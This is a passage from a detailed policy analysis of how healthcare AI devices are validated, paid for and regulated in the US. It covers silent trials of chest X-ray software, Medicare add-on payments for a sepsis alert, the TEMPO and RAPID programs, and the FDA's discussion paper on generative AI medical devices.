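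Many of the sources reviewed in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* recommend silent trials. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites recent work that found no formal guidance on how to run them and wide variation in how researchers report them. Hospitals should also check whether they need ethical approval. In the United States, silent trials typically qualify for expedited review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*, but the ethics board must also decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

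The hospital in the example takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, so a three-month trial covers 6,000, of which 120 show a collapsed lung. The software flags 96 of the 120, a sensitivity of 80%. The 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 86%, which excludes the vendor's figure of 90%. The software also raises 353 false alarms, so its specificity is 94% and about one alert in five is correct.

Splitting the results by type of X-ray explains the shortfall.

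| | Standard X-rays | Bedside X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays taken | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Collapsed lungs | 70 | 50 |
| Collapsed lungs flagged | 63 (90%) | 33 (66%) |
| False alarms | 172 | 181 |

The software performs as advertised on the kind of X-ray the vendor tested, but badly on the kind it excluded. Asking Cajas Ordóñez's question about exclusions would have alerted the hospital to this risk before it spent any money.

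The trial also measures current practice without the software. X-rays showing a collapsed lung now wait a median of 50 minutes before a radiologist opens them. If the wait had been five minutes, the hospital could have stopped there, because even perfect software would have saved little time.

The trial is fairly cheap for a hospital of this size. The software's results differ from the radiologists' reports on 377 X-rays, and a second radiologist will need about 19 hours to review them at three minutes each. This review won't find cases that both the software and the first radiologist missed unless it also includes a sample of the X-rays where their findings matched. Connecting the software to the hospital's systems may well cost more than the reading.

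#### The launch and the rule for withdrawal

A silent trial cannot show how people will react to the software. Hashimoto and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For example, a radiologist might look too quickly at an X-ray that the software did not flag. A hospital can find out whether this happens only by turning the alerts on.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends starting with a limited pilot and deciding beforehand what would count as success and what would lead the hospital to suspend the tool or stop using it. The hospital therefore approves the software only for standard X-rays, all of which come from its emergency department, and not for bedside X-rays. For six months, it turns the alerts on in a randomly chosen half of the weeks and runs the software silently in the others, so that it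 can compare the two fairly. Staff can expect two or three alerts a day while the alerts are on.

| Decision | Rule set before launch |
|---|---|
| Keep | In weeks with alerts, the median wait for collapsed lungs is at least 15 minutes shorter, and other X-rays wait no more than five minutes longer |
| Suspend | The software flags fewer than 56 of 70 collapsed lungs in a quarter, or the vendor changes the version without notice |
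| Withdraw | Waits are no shorter after six months, or the vendor has not fixed the cause of a suspension within 60 days |

The limit on other X-rays exists because moving some patients up the queue delays the rest, including anyone whose collapsed lung the software missed. Like the threshold in the brain-bleed example, the figure of 56 is low enough that chance alone would rarely trigger a suspension.

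Results between "keep" and "withdraw," such as a wait eight minutes shorter, go back to the committee. The approval has an end date, so the software comes off the list unless someone makes a case for renewing the approval. The committee would have few published examples to guide it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations retire models in routine practice.

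Waiting time is a process measure. With only about 70 collapsed lungs in each half of the comparison, the hospital cannot realistically learn whether fewer patients die.

### What small hospitals and practices can do

The shortage of cases that makes monitoring unreliable in small hospitals also affects silent trials. A hospital that takes 200 chest X-rays a month would see only about 12 collapsed lungs in three months and would need two and a half years to see 120.

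Small hospitals that see too few cases to finish a silent trial quickly could run one together. Ten of them could reach 120 cases in three months, although the pooled result could hide a problem caused by one hospital's outdated X-ray machine. A single hospital could instead ask the vendor to run the software on the hospital's stored X-rays from the past two and a half years. This is weaker evidence than a live test because the equipment may have changed, but it still uses the hospital's own patients. A small hospital could also adopt a larger neighbor's formulary if it first checks that the two have similar disease rates.

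Chauhan notes that independent practices bear the same legal and clinical exposure as large health systems but lack their data engineers and AI committees. He writes that no trusted entity is coming to help private practices with validation, and cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI professionally and 88% said validation by such an entity would make them more comfortable adopting it.

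Chauhan recommends getting commitments in writing. The contract should set performance baselines and require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, along with data showing that performance has held up. The practice should be able to stay on a stable version while it considers an update, and to shut the software off within hours without waiting for the vendor's support desk. Chauhan also wants a system that can reconstruct what the software showed for a particular patient three years earlier, in case of a malpractice claim.

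He would reject a vendor that refuses to put these terms in writing. A five-doctor practice has little power to negotiate them, but it loses nothing by rejecting software that was never going to help. The American Hospital Association's position that vendors should be mostly responsible for monitoring makes the most sense for buyers of this size. A contract may compensate a practice for software that fails, but someone still has to test the software to notice the failure.

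### Countries that import devices on the strength of FDA clearance

Abulibdeh and colleagues call FDA clearance a "de facto passport" for selling AI devices abroad. They worry most about low- and middle-income countries whose regulators lack the means to assess the software themselves. *AI Medical Devices*, the 1 September episode of the podcast Somewhere on Earth, discussed this part of the study and why countries such as Uganda, where one of the study's authors works, could face particular risks.

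The study gives little evidence that FDA clearance serves as a passport to other countries' markets. It cites a 2020 article about a database of FDA-approved AI devices, but doesn't count the countries that accept clearance or the products sold because of it. The example it names, Watson for Oncology, never had FDA clearance. The study also cites a review of AI in poorer countries' health systems, which found that tools were unreliable and poorly adapted to local workflows. Those are good reasons to test imported software, whichever regulator authorized it.

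Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, a humorous column in the Australian trade press, repeated the claim that other countries have traditionally treated FDA approval as a passport, but added in a footnote, "In the last few years, maybe not so much." A joke given without reasons is weak evidence, but the study has no recent figures to check it against. If richer countries have begun to rely less on the FDA, the problem would be concentrated in countries that cannot afford to do their own checks.

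Local testing matters at least as much for a country as for a hospital. In *James Zou*, a March 2026 interview in European Medical Journal, the AI researcher gives the example of a skin-disease system trained mainly on European patients, which clinicians elsewhere may want to test on other skin tones. The collapsed-lung software could have a similar problem in a country with a lot of tuberculosis, which can leave air-filled cavities that look like a collapsed lung on an X-ray. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 12% and 2% of patients still had a collapsed lung, the share of alerts that were correct would fall from 27% to 13%.

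A clinic might also use the software for a purpose FDA reviewers never assessed. The FDA cleared it to sort a queue for radiologists, but in a clinic with no radiologist, staff may treat an alert as the diagnosis and put a chest tube into a patient who does not need one.

However, keeping the software out can also harm patients where X-rays would otherwise go unread for a week. PHTI's principle of comparing a tool with the care patients actually get is especially relevant here. Software that raises many false alarms could still help there if a trained person can check the X-rays it flags.

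Abulibdeh and colleagues want the World Health Organization (WHO) to require local validation and equity safeguards before companies deploy devices internationally. They say WHO guidance already emphasizes a clearly stated use, validation on representative outside data and stronger monitoring after sale. The WHO mostly issues voluntary guidance, so national regulators would have to enforce any requirement, and the countries most at risk have the weakest regulators. Neighboring countries could share the work by assembling a collection of local X-rays and asking every vendor to test its software on them before a sale. That would catch the tuberculosis problem, but each clinic would still have to make sure a qualified person reads the X-rays.

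## Calls to tie payment to proven benefit

Hospitals can ask vendors for better evidence, but vendors have little reason to produce it if they are paid either way. Abulibdeh and colleagues say this is one of several reasons for the shortage of outcome trials. They want private insurers and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans, to tie payment to "demonstrated clinical benefit rather than regulatory status alone."

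Their argument has four steps:

1. A company gains money and reputation by reaching the market quickly, and investors value a startup largely by milestones such as FDA clearance.
2. Insurers cover a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown that it helps patients.
3. An outcome trial is expensive, may fail, and brings in little extra income soon.
4. Companies therefore skip outcome trials, and would run more of them if payment depended on the results.

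The study counted trials but did not measure investments or insurance payments, so it relies on citations for its claims about trial costs, investors and insurers. Few people would dispute that trials are expensive, and investors plausibly care about clearance. The claim about insurers is the most doubtful, and the proposed remedy depends on it.

### Coverage and payment

An insurer covers a product when it agrees in principle to pay for it. Medicare covers a device only if it is "reasonable and necessary" for treatment, and FDA clearance does not establish that. Coverage does not guarantee the maker or the hospital any extra money.

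CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) explains that Medicare generally pays a hospital a single sum for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and how ill the patient is. Using AI to read a CT scan during the stay usually doesn't change that sum, so the hospital has to pay for the software out of it, as it does for other equipment.

Abulibdeh and colleagues write that coverage creates "revenue streams" for cleared devices, but they do not count how many of the 1,357 devices bring in a separate payment. Insurers "cover" most cleared AI in the loose sense that they don't stop hospitals from using it. When a device brings in no separate payment, hospitals pay for it from their own budgets, so CMS has no separate payment to withhold.

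A US rule issued in January 2021 would have given four years of automatic, immediate Medicare coverage to devices that the FDA had designated as breakthroughs. The Biden administration repealed it over concerns about safety and clinical benefit, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CMS Finalizes Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies Coverage Pathway*.

A single payment per stay gives hospitals an incentive to buy software that gets patients home earlier, because they keep the savings. Medicare also cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return too often, and from fiscal year 2030 it will include sepsis patients in that calculation. A hospital could then save money by buying a sepsis alert that prevents readmissions, even if the vendor had never run a trial. However, readmissions are an imperfect measure of benefit. Patients who die cannot be readmitted, so an alert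 that saved very sick patients might raise a hospital's readmission rate.

### The add-on payment for a sepsis alert

Medicare's New Technology Add-on Payment is an exception to the single sum. It can give a hospital extra money for each stay in which the hospital uses an approved product. The product normally has to be new, be costly and offer a substantial clinical improvement over existing technologies, according to Healthcare Dive.

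Some products have not had to meet the last of these tests because they qualified through an alternative route, open to devices in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program. The program is for products expected to improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The designation is based on a product's promise, and a company can receive it before the FDA has authorized the device.

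Bayesian Health used this route for its sepsis alert. The FDA cleared the software on 30 April 2026, one day before CMS's deadline. *Bayesian Health Receives First Ever FDA Clearance for Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a company announcement carried by BioSpace, presented the clearance as a step toward the add-on payment and as support for the "financial case" for the product. CMS approved the payment on 31 July, at up to $61.84 per case from 1 October.

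Most commenters supported the application, but others questioned the software's performance or argued that hospitals should treat it as an ordinary operating cost. According to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by an association of hospital finance professionals, CMS replied that the software did not have to prove substantial clinical improvement. The agency instead considered the average cost per patient, how often hospitals were likely to use the software, and billing codes. The missed sensitivity target and the disputed claim about sepsis deaths therefore could not affect the decision.

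CMS approved 16 products through the alternative route for fiscal year 2027, five of which rely on AI or other automated analysis. The maximum payment is 65% of a product's average cost, so it also indicates the average cost CMS accepted.

| Product | Purpose | Maximum payment per case | Implied average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device | Warns of sepsis | $61.84 | $95 |
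| Aidoc BriefCase-Triage | Flags urgent findings on CT scans | $137.53 | $212 |
| Nelli Seizure Monitoring System | Identifies seizures from audio and video | $975 | $1,500 |
| Ceribell Delirium Monitor | Detects delirium from brain activity | $2,171 | $3,340 |
| InVision Precision Cardiac Amyloid | Flags a rare heart disease on ultrasound | $2,275 | $3,500 |

A hospital that used the sepsis alert in 5,000 eligible stays a year could receive at most $309,000 toward a bill of about $476,000. The real amount would probably be lower, because Medicare makes the add-on payment only when a stay costs more than its standard payment. The amount would not depend on how many lives the alert saved.

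Basing the payment on cost can have odd results. CMS first proposed a maximum of $162.50 for InVision's software. The company then submitted a new cost of $3,500 per patient, citing the rarity of the disease, the software's value to patients and the price of computing, and the maximum rose fourteenfold. With a subscription, the add-on payment could double if a hospital used the software on half as many patients. At $500,000 a year, the software costs $100 per patient if the hospital uses it on 5,000 patients and $200 if it uses it on 2,500. CMS asked how it should handle subscriptions but made no changes for 2027.

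Medicare agreed to pay extra for the sepsis alert without evidence that it improves outcomes, which supports part of the researchers' argument. But the company needed the breakthrough designation as well as clearance to qualify, and most AI devices have no such payment.

### Medicare closes the easier route

In the same rule, CMS repealed the alternative route. From fiscal year 2028, new applicants will have to show a substantial clinical improvement. CMS said the easier route may have reduced companies' incentive to collect data on patient outcomes, which is close to the researchers' argument. The August study came out 19 days later, so the repeal was not a response to it.

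*CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*, in Becker's Spine Review, notes that 16 of the 19 new approvals for 2027 came through the route CMS is closing. CMS turned down only one of the 17 products it assessed that way, because the FDA had not authorized it in time. Of the seven products that faced the full test, three passed, all of them drugs or gene and cell therapies.

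The one software product among the seven was Glytec's Command Center, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. CMS had doubts about its clinical benefit but rejected it because it was not new. The agency judged the software substantially similar to its predicate device and dated its newness from August 2017. Many AI companies win 510(k) clearance by showing that their product is similar to an older one, and CMS could refuse them extra payment because of that similarity.

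Timing is another difficulty, because a product counts as new for only two to three years, often starting when the FDA authorizes it. Under the three-phase proposal, a company would run its outcome trial after clearance, so the results might arrive when the product no longer qualified for the add-on payment. To use the results to win the payment, the company would have to start the trial much earlier.

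The full test does not necessarily require an outcome trial either. A product can qualify by substantially improving diagnosis or treatment, and CMS says it does not strictly require peer-reviewed studies that compare the product directly with alternatives. After the repeal, companies will have to supply more evidence of benefit, but some of it may still be about accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

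The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, supported the repeal. ACC's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that the American College of Cardiology objected. Opponents argued that the easier route helped hospitals adopt important devices early, and that CMS had no data showing that the route had led to bad approvals or wasted money. The lack of data is a fair criticism of the evidence for the repeal, although CMS would have had great difficulty measuring the benefits of products whose makers did not have to demonstrate any.

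CMS softened the change in response. A device that had breakthrough designation by 30 September 2026 and receives FDA authorization by 1 May 2028 can still use the easier route for payments through fiscal year 2029. The new policy will therefore not have its full effect for several years.

### AdvaMed's case that Medicare pays too little

AdvaMed, the main trade association for device makers, starts from a different problem than the researchers do. In a letter to the US health department in February 2026, six months before the study, it argued that "outdated Medicare laws and regulations" keep patients from useful technology, including AI. It said that CMS had spent eight years asking for comments on digital medicine while doing little to clarify coverage or payment. AdvaMed added that Medicare's decisions affect more than its 67 million enrollees because Medicaid and private insurers often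 follow them.

Its best example is Medicare's temporary "pass-through" payment for some new devices used in outpatient care. To qualify, a device must touch human tissue and be implanted, inserted or applied to a wound. These conditions have nothing to do with evidence, so software that reads scans would not qualify even if a flawless trial showed that it saved lives.

Since 2023, CMS has paid separately for certain software services in outpatient departments. AdvaMed welcomes this policy but wants it written into the regulations. AdvaMed also asks CMS to keep new software in a temporary payment category for at least five years, because changes in the payment rate can discourage hospitals from using it.

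Medicare's rules support AdvaMed more than the researchers on whether payment follows clearance. AdvaMed's wider claim is harder to assess. AdvaMed represents companies that would earn more if Medicare paid more, and it doesn't say how many patients missed out on a helpful AI tool. Without outcome trials, it is also hard to know which tools help. Five years of stable payment would be easier to justify if companies had to measure patient outcomes during that time.

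### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA and CMS are running a pilot, Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO), that links the use of a device to data collection. A company can offer a digital health device for a new use before the FDA has authorized that use. The FDA agrees not to enforce certain requirements, and the company collects patient data and reports back.

ACCESS, a Medicare experiment that began in July 2026, pays organizations to manage patients' chronic conditions and links the payment to measured results. Medicare pays the organization providing the care rather than paying for the device, although a device maker can take part as a care provider. The FDA's permission applies only within ACCESS.

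The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists eligible conditions, including high blood pressure, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA plans to select up to about ten US companies in each of four clinical areas. It asks applicants for performance goals, a statistical plan for patient outcomes and a schedule of interim reports, and expects them to apply for marketing authorization later. Patients must give enhanced consent, according to the law firm Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

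In July the FDA announced the first participant in its TEMPO pilot, Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) describes a Dexcom program that gives patients glucose data and "AI insights" and may lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, in people with prediabetes. The agency says it has not yet evaluated whether the program works for this use.

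HbA1c would be a surrogate endpoint under the August study's definitions, despite the pilot's name. It is useful because high blood sugar damages the body over time, but a small fall in HbA1c does not show that anyone avoided a heart attack. Products for pain or depression could come closer to a patient-centered outcome by measuring symptoms that affect daily life.

The FDA's list of information that applicants might provide does not mention a comparison group. People often join a health program when their readings are unusually high, and those readings tend to fall afterward anyway. Patients in ACCESS may also receive coaching or new drugs. If Dexcom reports only that HbA1c fell, nobody will know how much of the drop its program caused.

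TEMPO is also too narrow to fill the gap that the August study found, because most authorized AI devices are in radiology.

### Paying while the evidence comes in

Supporters of temporary payment often say that companies can't measure a product's outcomes until patients use it, but hospitals and insurers hesitate to adopt it without evidence of those outcomes. Becaris Publishing's *FDA and CMS Launch TEMPO Pilot* presents TEMPO and ACCESS as an attempt to solve this problem.

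The problem is real for a small company with no sales, but it does not explain most of the missing trials. Hospitals already use many AI devices without a separate payment, so there are plenty of patients to study. The evidence usually lacks a comparison with similar patients treated without the device. Higher payments will not produce that comparison unless the payer asks for one.

Medicare's Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies, a small program that covers devices temporarily, replaced the repealed 2021 rule. CMS aims to decide on national coverage within six months of FDA authorization, and companies can fill gaps in the evidence with further studies. But the program accepts up to five candidates a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes rule for breakthrough devices*. Those candidates can be devices of any kind, while the FDA now authorizes hundreds of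 AI devices a year.

On 7 August 2026, CMS proposed RAPID, a faster route to Medicare coverage. Before authorization, a company would run a study that enrolls Medicare patients and measures outcomes acceptable to both CMS and the FDA. If patients did better, CMS would propose national coverage on the day the FDA authorized the device. If gaps in the evidence remained, CMS could require more research as a condition of coverage. CMS's *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026) says such coverage should be time-limited.

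RAPID would reward the kind of trial the researchers want, but few AI companies could use it. A device must have a breakthrough designation, and Medicare must be able to pay for it separately. It must also reach the market through De Novo or premarket approval, which few AI devices do, or through 510(k) with a recent De Novo device as its main predicate. FDA Law Blog's *RAPID Device Coverage* also predicts that the conditions will exclude many devices.

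Medicare could get more evidence from the add-on payments it already makes. It could, for example, pay for the sepsis alert only in hospitals that switch the alert on and off in randomly chosen wards. A trial of this kind would need an estimated 19,000 sepsis patients, as calculated earlier. If sepsis occurs in 3% of hospital visits, the trial would cover about 630,000 visits, half of them with the alert on. Even at the full $61.84 for each visit with the alert on, Medicare would pay about $20 million, or roughly 1% of the $1.7 billion that HFMA reports for all add-on payments in 2027.

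The trial would have other costs, and hospitals would need a reason to leave the alert off in some wards. Medicare could pay them the same amount for every patient in the trial, whether the alert was on or off, which would double the $20 million. Medicare would also have to set an end date in advance and stop paying if the company did not deliver the results by then. Otherwise hospitals could start to depend on the money before anyone knew whether the alert saved lives.

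## What the FDA has proposed and done

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have responded publicly to the August study. Regulators do not respond to most research papers, so the lack of a response is weak evidence about whether officials accept the finding. The agency's closest statement on the subject is its 2025 request for comments on real-world performance.

The FDA has been deciding how much evidence AI devices need. In April it refused to exempt some radiology software from review, and on 18 August, a day before the study appeared, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The discussion paper gives detailed ideas about testing, but none would require a company to show that its device improves patient outcomes.

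### The discussion paper's scope and legal standing

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency states that the paper proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications. It also leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses.

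Formal policy could be months or years away, according to a law firm alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA moved in similar stages on AI devices in general, publishing a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the generative AI paper drew more than 500 comments. On 20 October, the day after the comment period closed, American and British regulators were still discussing how to build suitable frameworks, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

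Generative AI creates content, such as text or images, in response to what a user enters. A conventional program that looks for brain bleeds takes one kind of scan and gives one of a few outputs, so its maker can test it on a representative sample. A chatbot accepts almost any question and may answer the same one differently the next day. In *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical."

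The discussion paper would cover very few devices now on sale. Mesko found none that used generative AI as of September, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names one, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared through 510(k) on 23 December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, says the product has a conversational interface but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision.

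### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a generative device on a grid, with one axis for how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease; directing an action, such as urging someone to seek emergency care; acting under a clinician's supervision; and acting alone.

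The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even if clinicians supervise both functions equally closely.

A company could not lower a tool's risk rating just by softening its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific, even if it never uses the word "recommend." Adding "talk to your doctor" may not lower the rating either. The FDA is also considering higher ratings for measurements that users cannot check and for tools that patients use themselves, because patients are less likely to spot a mistake.

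*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right, because a device's independence affects whether anyone will catch an error but not how often the device makes one. An autonomous program that is wrong once in ten cases occupies the same place on the grid as one that is wrong once in 10,000. The grid can help decide how much testing a device needs, but the tests still have to establish whether the device is good enough.

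Covington points out that the FDA does not match the grid's regions to Classes I, II and III or specify the tests for each region. So a company could agree with the agency about where its product belongs on the grid and still not know whether it has to run a trial.

### Testing devices the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for generative devices, similar to the way doctors are assessed. Medical schools and licensing boards test a range of skills rather than every case a doctor might meet, and then supervise trainees as they treat patients. Under the FDA's approach, a company would test the finished product rather than the underlying AI model by itself.

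The first part, benchmarking, involves no patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and a company would test the ones relevant to its device.

| Group | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended purpose, and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as doses, and clear communication |
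| Generalizability | Consistency when testers repeat or reword a question, and performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic skills (for software that carries out tasks in several steps) | Planning safely, noticing when a tool fails, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action |

The company would set its pass marks in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer, but could be AI models. Published test questions make a weak exam because a model may have been trained on them. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA therefore asks whether outside organizations could maintain test sets. If several companies' products took the same confidential exam, reviewers could also compare them directly.

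Benchmarking would address one weakness that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, the shortage of results for different groups of patients. The FDA's list includes performance across dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

The second part, clinical confirmation, tests the device in real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, in increasing order of rigor:

1. The company runs the device on stored information from real patients.
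2. A hospital runs it in shadow mode, as in the silent trial described earlier.
3. Actors trained to play patients use it.
4. Clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, which may be randomized.

The FDA writes that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case."

Many medical questions have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice." A device could meet the second standard while performing worse than almost half of all clinicians. Such a device might greatly help patients who would otherwise see nobody, but it might give worse care to those who would otherwise see a specialist.

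### Two devices on the grid

The FDA does not prescribe tests for particular products, so this comparison shows only one plausible way to apply its ideas. Both products are invented but build on examples in the paper. One is a chatbot that advises patients about rashes and might suggest hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy. The other reads the records and scans of patients with a suspected stroke and starts an order for a clot-dissolving drug, but a doctor must approve the order.

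| | Rash chatbot | Stroke software |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Directs a patient's action | Acts under a doctor's supervision |
| Consequences of an error | Usually limited | Severe |
| Main benchmarks | Recognizing emergencies, staying on topic, clear language | Reasons not to give the drug, correct doses, stopping for approval |
| Likely clinical confirmation | Stored patient questions, then actors | Shadow mode, then a prospective study |
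| What the tests would show | Whether its advice matches clinicians' advice | Whether its orders match specialists' decisions |
| What could remain unknown | Whether patients recover sooner | Whether more patients survive without disability |

The chatbot is hard to classify because the risk can change during a conversation. A patient asking about a rash might mention, six messages in, that her lips are swelling and she feels short of breath. She may be having a severe allergic reaction, and a wrong answer could kill her. The FDA therefore wants to assess such products over realistic conversations. Testers would also mark the chatbot down if it sent everyone with a rash to the emergency room.

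The stroke software has a more obvious danger. Clot-dissolving drugs can limit the damage from a stroke caused by a clot, but they can be fatal when the cause is a bleed. If the company ran the software in shadow mode on 300 patients and found no dangerous orders, the true rate of dangerous orders could still be as high as 1%, because when a test finds no errors in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is approximately 3 ÷ n. The company would need about 3,000 patients without a dangerous order to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

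Running each of the 300 cases ten times would show whether the software gives consistent answers, but would be less informative than testing 3,000 patients. The FDA concedes that some confirmation studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" and asks how large they should be.

The stroke software would be a strong candidate for a prospective study, but the company might choose to measure how often doctors accepted the orders or how many minutes the software saved. The FDA's description of clinical confirmation would not require the company to check whether patients could walk and speak three months later.

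### Devices built on another company's model

Many generative AI devices run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI system that often comes from a different company. The device maker may not know what data the model was trained on, and the model's developer may change it after the device is on sale. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. In 2024, an Innolitics author suggested repeating a performance test every night. The test could reveal a change within a day, but only if the change affected the kinds of cases in the test.

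The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file," in which a model developer would give the agency confidential information such as the origin of the training data, the model's known failures and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications if the developer agreed. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

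The FDA recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A confidential file would also leave doctors and hospitals unable to see the evidence, which is one of the main problems raised in the study.

In the meantime, companies can still use the ordinary route. On 16 September, four weeks after the FDA released the paper, DeepHealth announced 510(k) clearance for software that finds suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is built on a foundation model, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

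### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after launch. A company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, or watch for drift. Riskier devices might get closer checks. The agency has not decided how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals.

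Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper and strongly supports it. A study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no sales yet. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its argument is reasonable for checking whether a frequently updated product is still accurate.

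It is much weaker when the question is whether patients benefit, because the monitoring the FDA describes has no comparison group. Patients would also bear the extra uncertainty, so the FDA would need to specify which results would force a company to withdraw its product.

The FDA has suggested this exchange before. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, notes that the agency's guidance on De Novo and premarket approval already allows some questions about effectiveness to be resolved after authorization. In her firm's experience, the agency has been reluctant to allow this. She thinks that if it becomes more willing with generative devices, it might do the same for other types. Companies could then sell conventional AI devices with less evidence than they need now.

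### How far the paper answers the study

The FDA's idea of benchmarking is similar to Phase 0 of the three-phase proposal, and its idea of clinical confirmation partly overlaps with Phase 1. The paper has no equivalent of Phase 2, the trial of patient outcomes. The only step the FDA discusses for the period after clearance is monitoring.

In its press release, the FDA says the purpose of premarket testing is to check that a device "performs as intended." Four of the five methods of clinical confirmation could show little more than that. Tests on stored information, in shadow mode or with actors do not affect any patient's care, and clinicians who judge an output are not measuring its effect on the patient. A prospective study could measure that effect, but only if it had a suitable endpoint and a comparison group.

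A defender of the FDA's approach could point out that new doctors don't have to prove that patients live longer under their care. But new doctors spend years under supervision, and a flaw in a program can affect every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

The paper's ideas would barely affect the devices in the study, since hardly any of them are generative. Even if the FDA adopted every idea, a company could still sell a conventional program for flagging brain bleeds after testing it on stored scans. The clearest benefit would be to prevent the same shortage of evidence for generative devices, but that would depend on the FDA asking for patient outcomes where they matter most.

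### The petition to exempt radiology software

The Harrison.ai petition, which the FDA refused in April, would have reduced the evidence that companies must submit. The consultancy Rubrum Advising filed it for the company on 22 October 2025. It covered software that detects or diagnoses disease on scans and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. These types account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access to innovative radiology AI*. A maker with a 510(k) clearance for a relevant type of software could have launched new products without another application if it met certain conditions, including monitoring after sale.

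In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033. It says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there and blames regulation for the low figure. Regulation cannot be the whole explanation, because the FDA has authorized more than 1,200 radiology devices that hospitals are free to buy. Cost and the lack of separate payment are plausible reasons too. The company's argument about speed is stronger, since repeated applications can delay a maker that wants to add many new findings to one program.

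The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) warned that the exemption would have covered more than small changes, letting companies sell entirely new products, including ones with novel designs, without FDA review. The society also noted that prospective trials of AI devices remain relatively scarce.

The FDA denied the exemption request for radiology AI devices after receiving more than 45 comments. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* gives the agency's reasons, which included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey quotes the agency's view that an earlier clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes a new device would require. The FDA left the evidence requirements unchanged and suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans instead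 of an exemption.

Four months later, the discussion paper raised the possibility of relying more on monitoring. The two positions are compatible, because the petition would have removed FDA review for some products, while the paper would only change what reviewers ask for. But if the FDA adopts the idea, it will have to explain why monitoring justifies accepting less certainty about software whose answers vary when it is too limited to replace review of software that marks spots on a scan.

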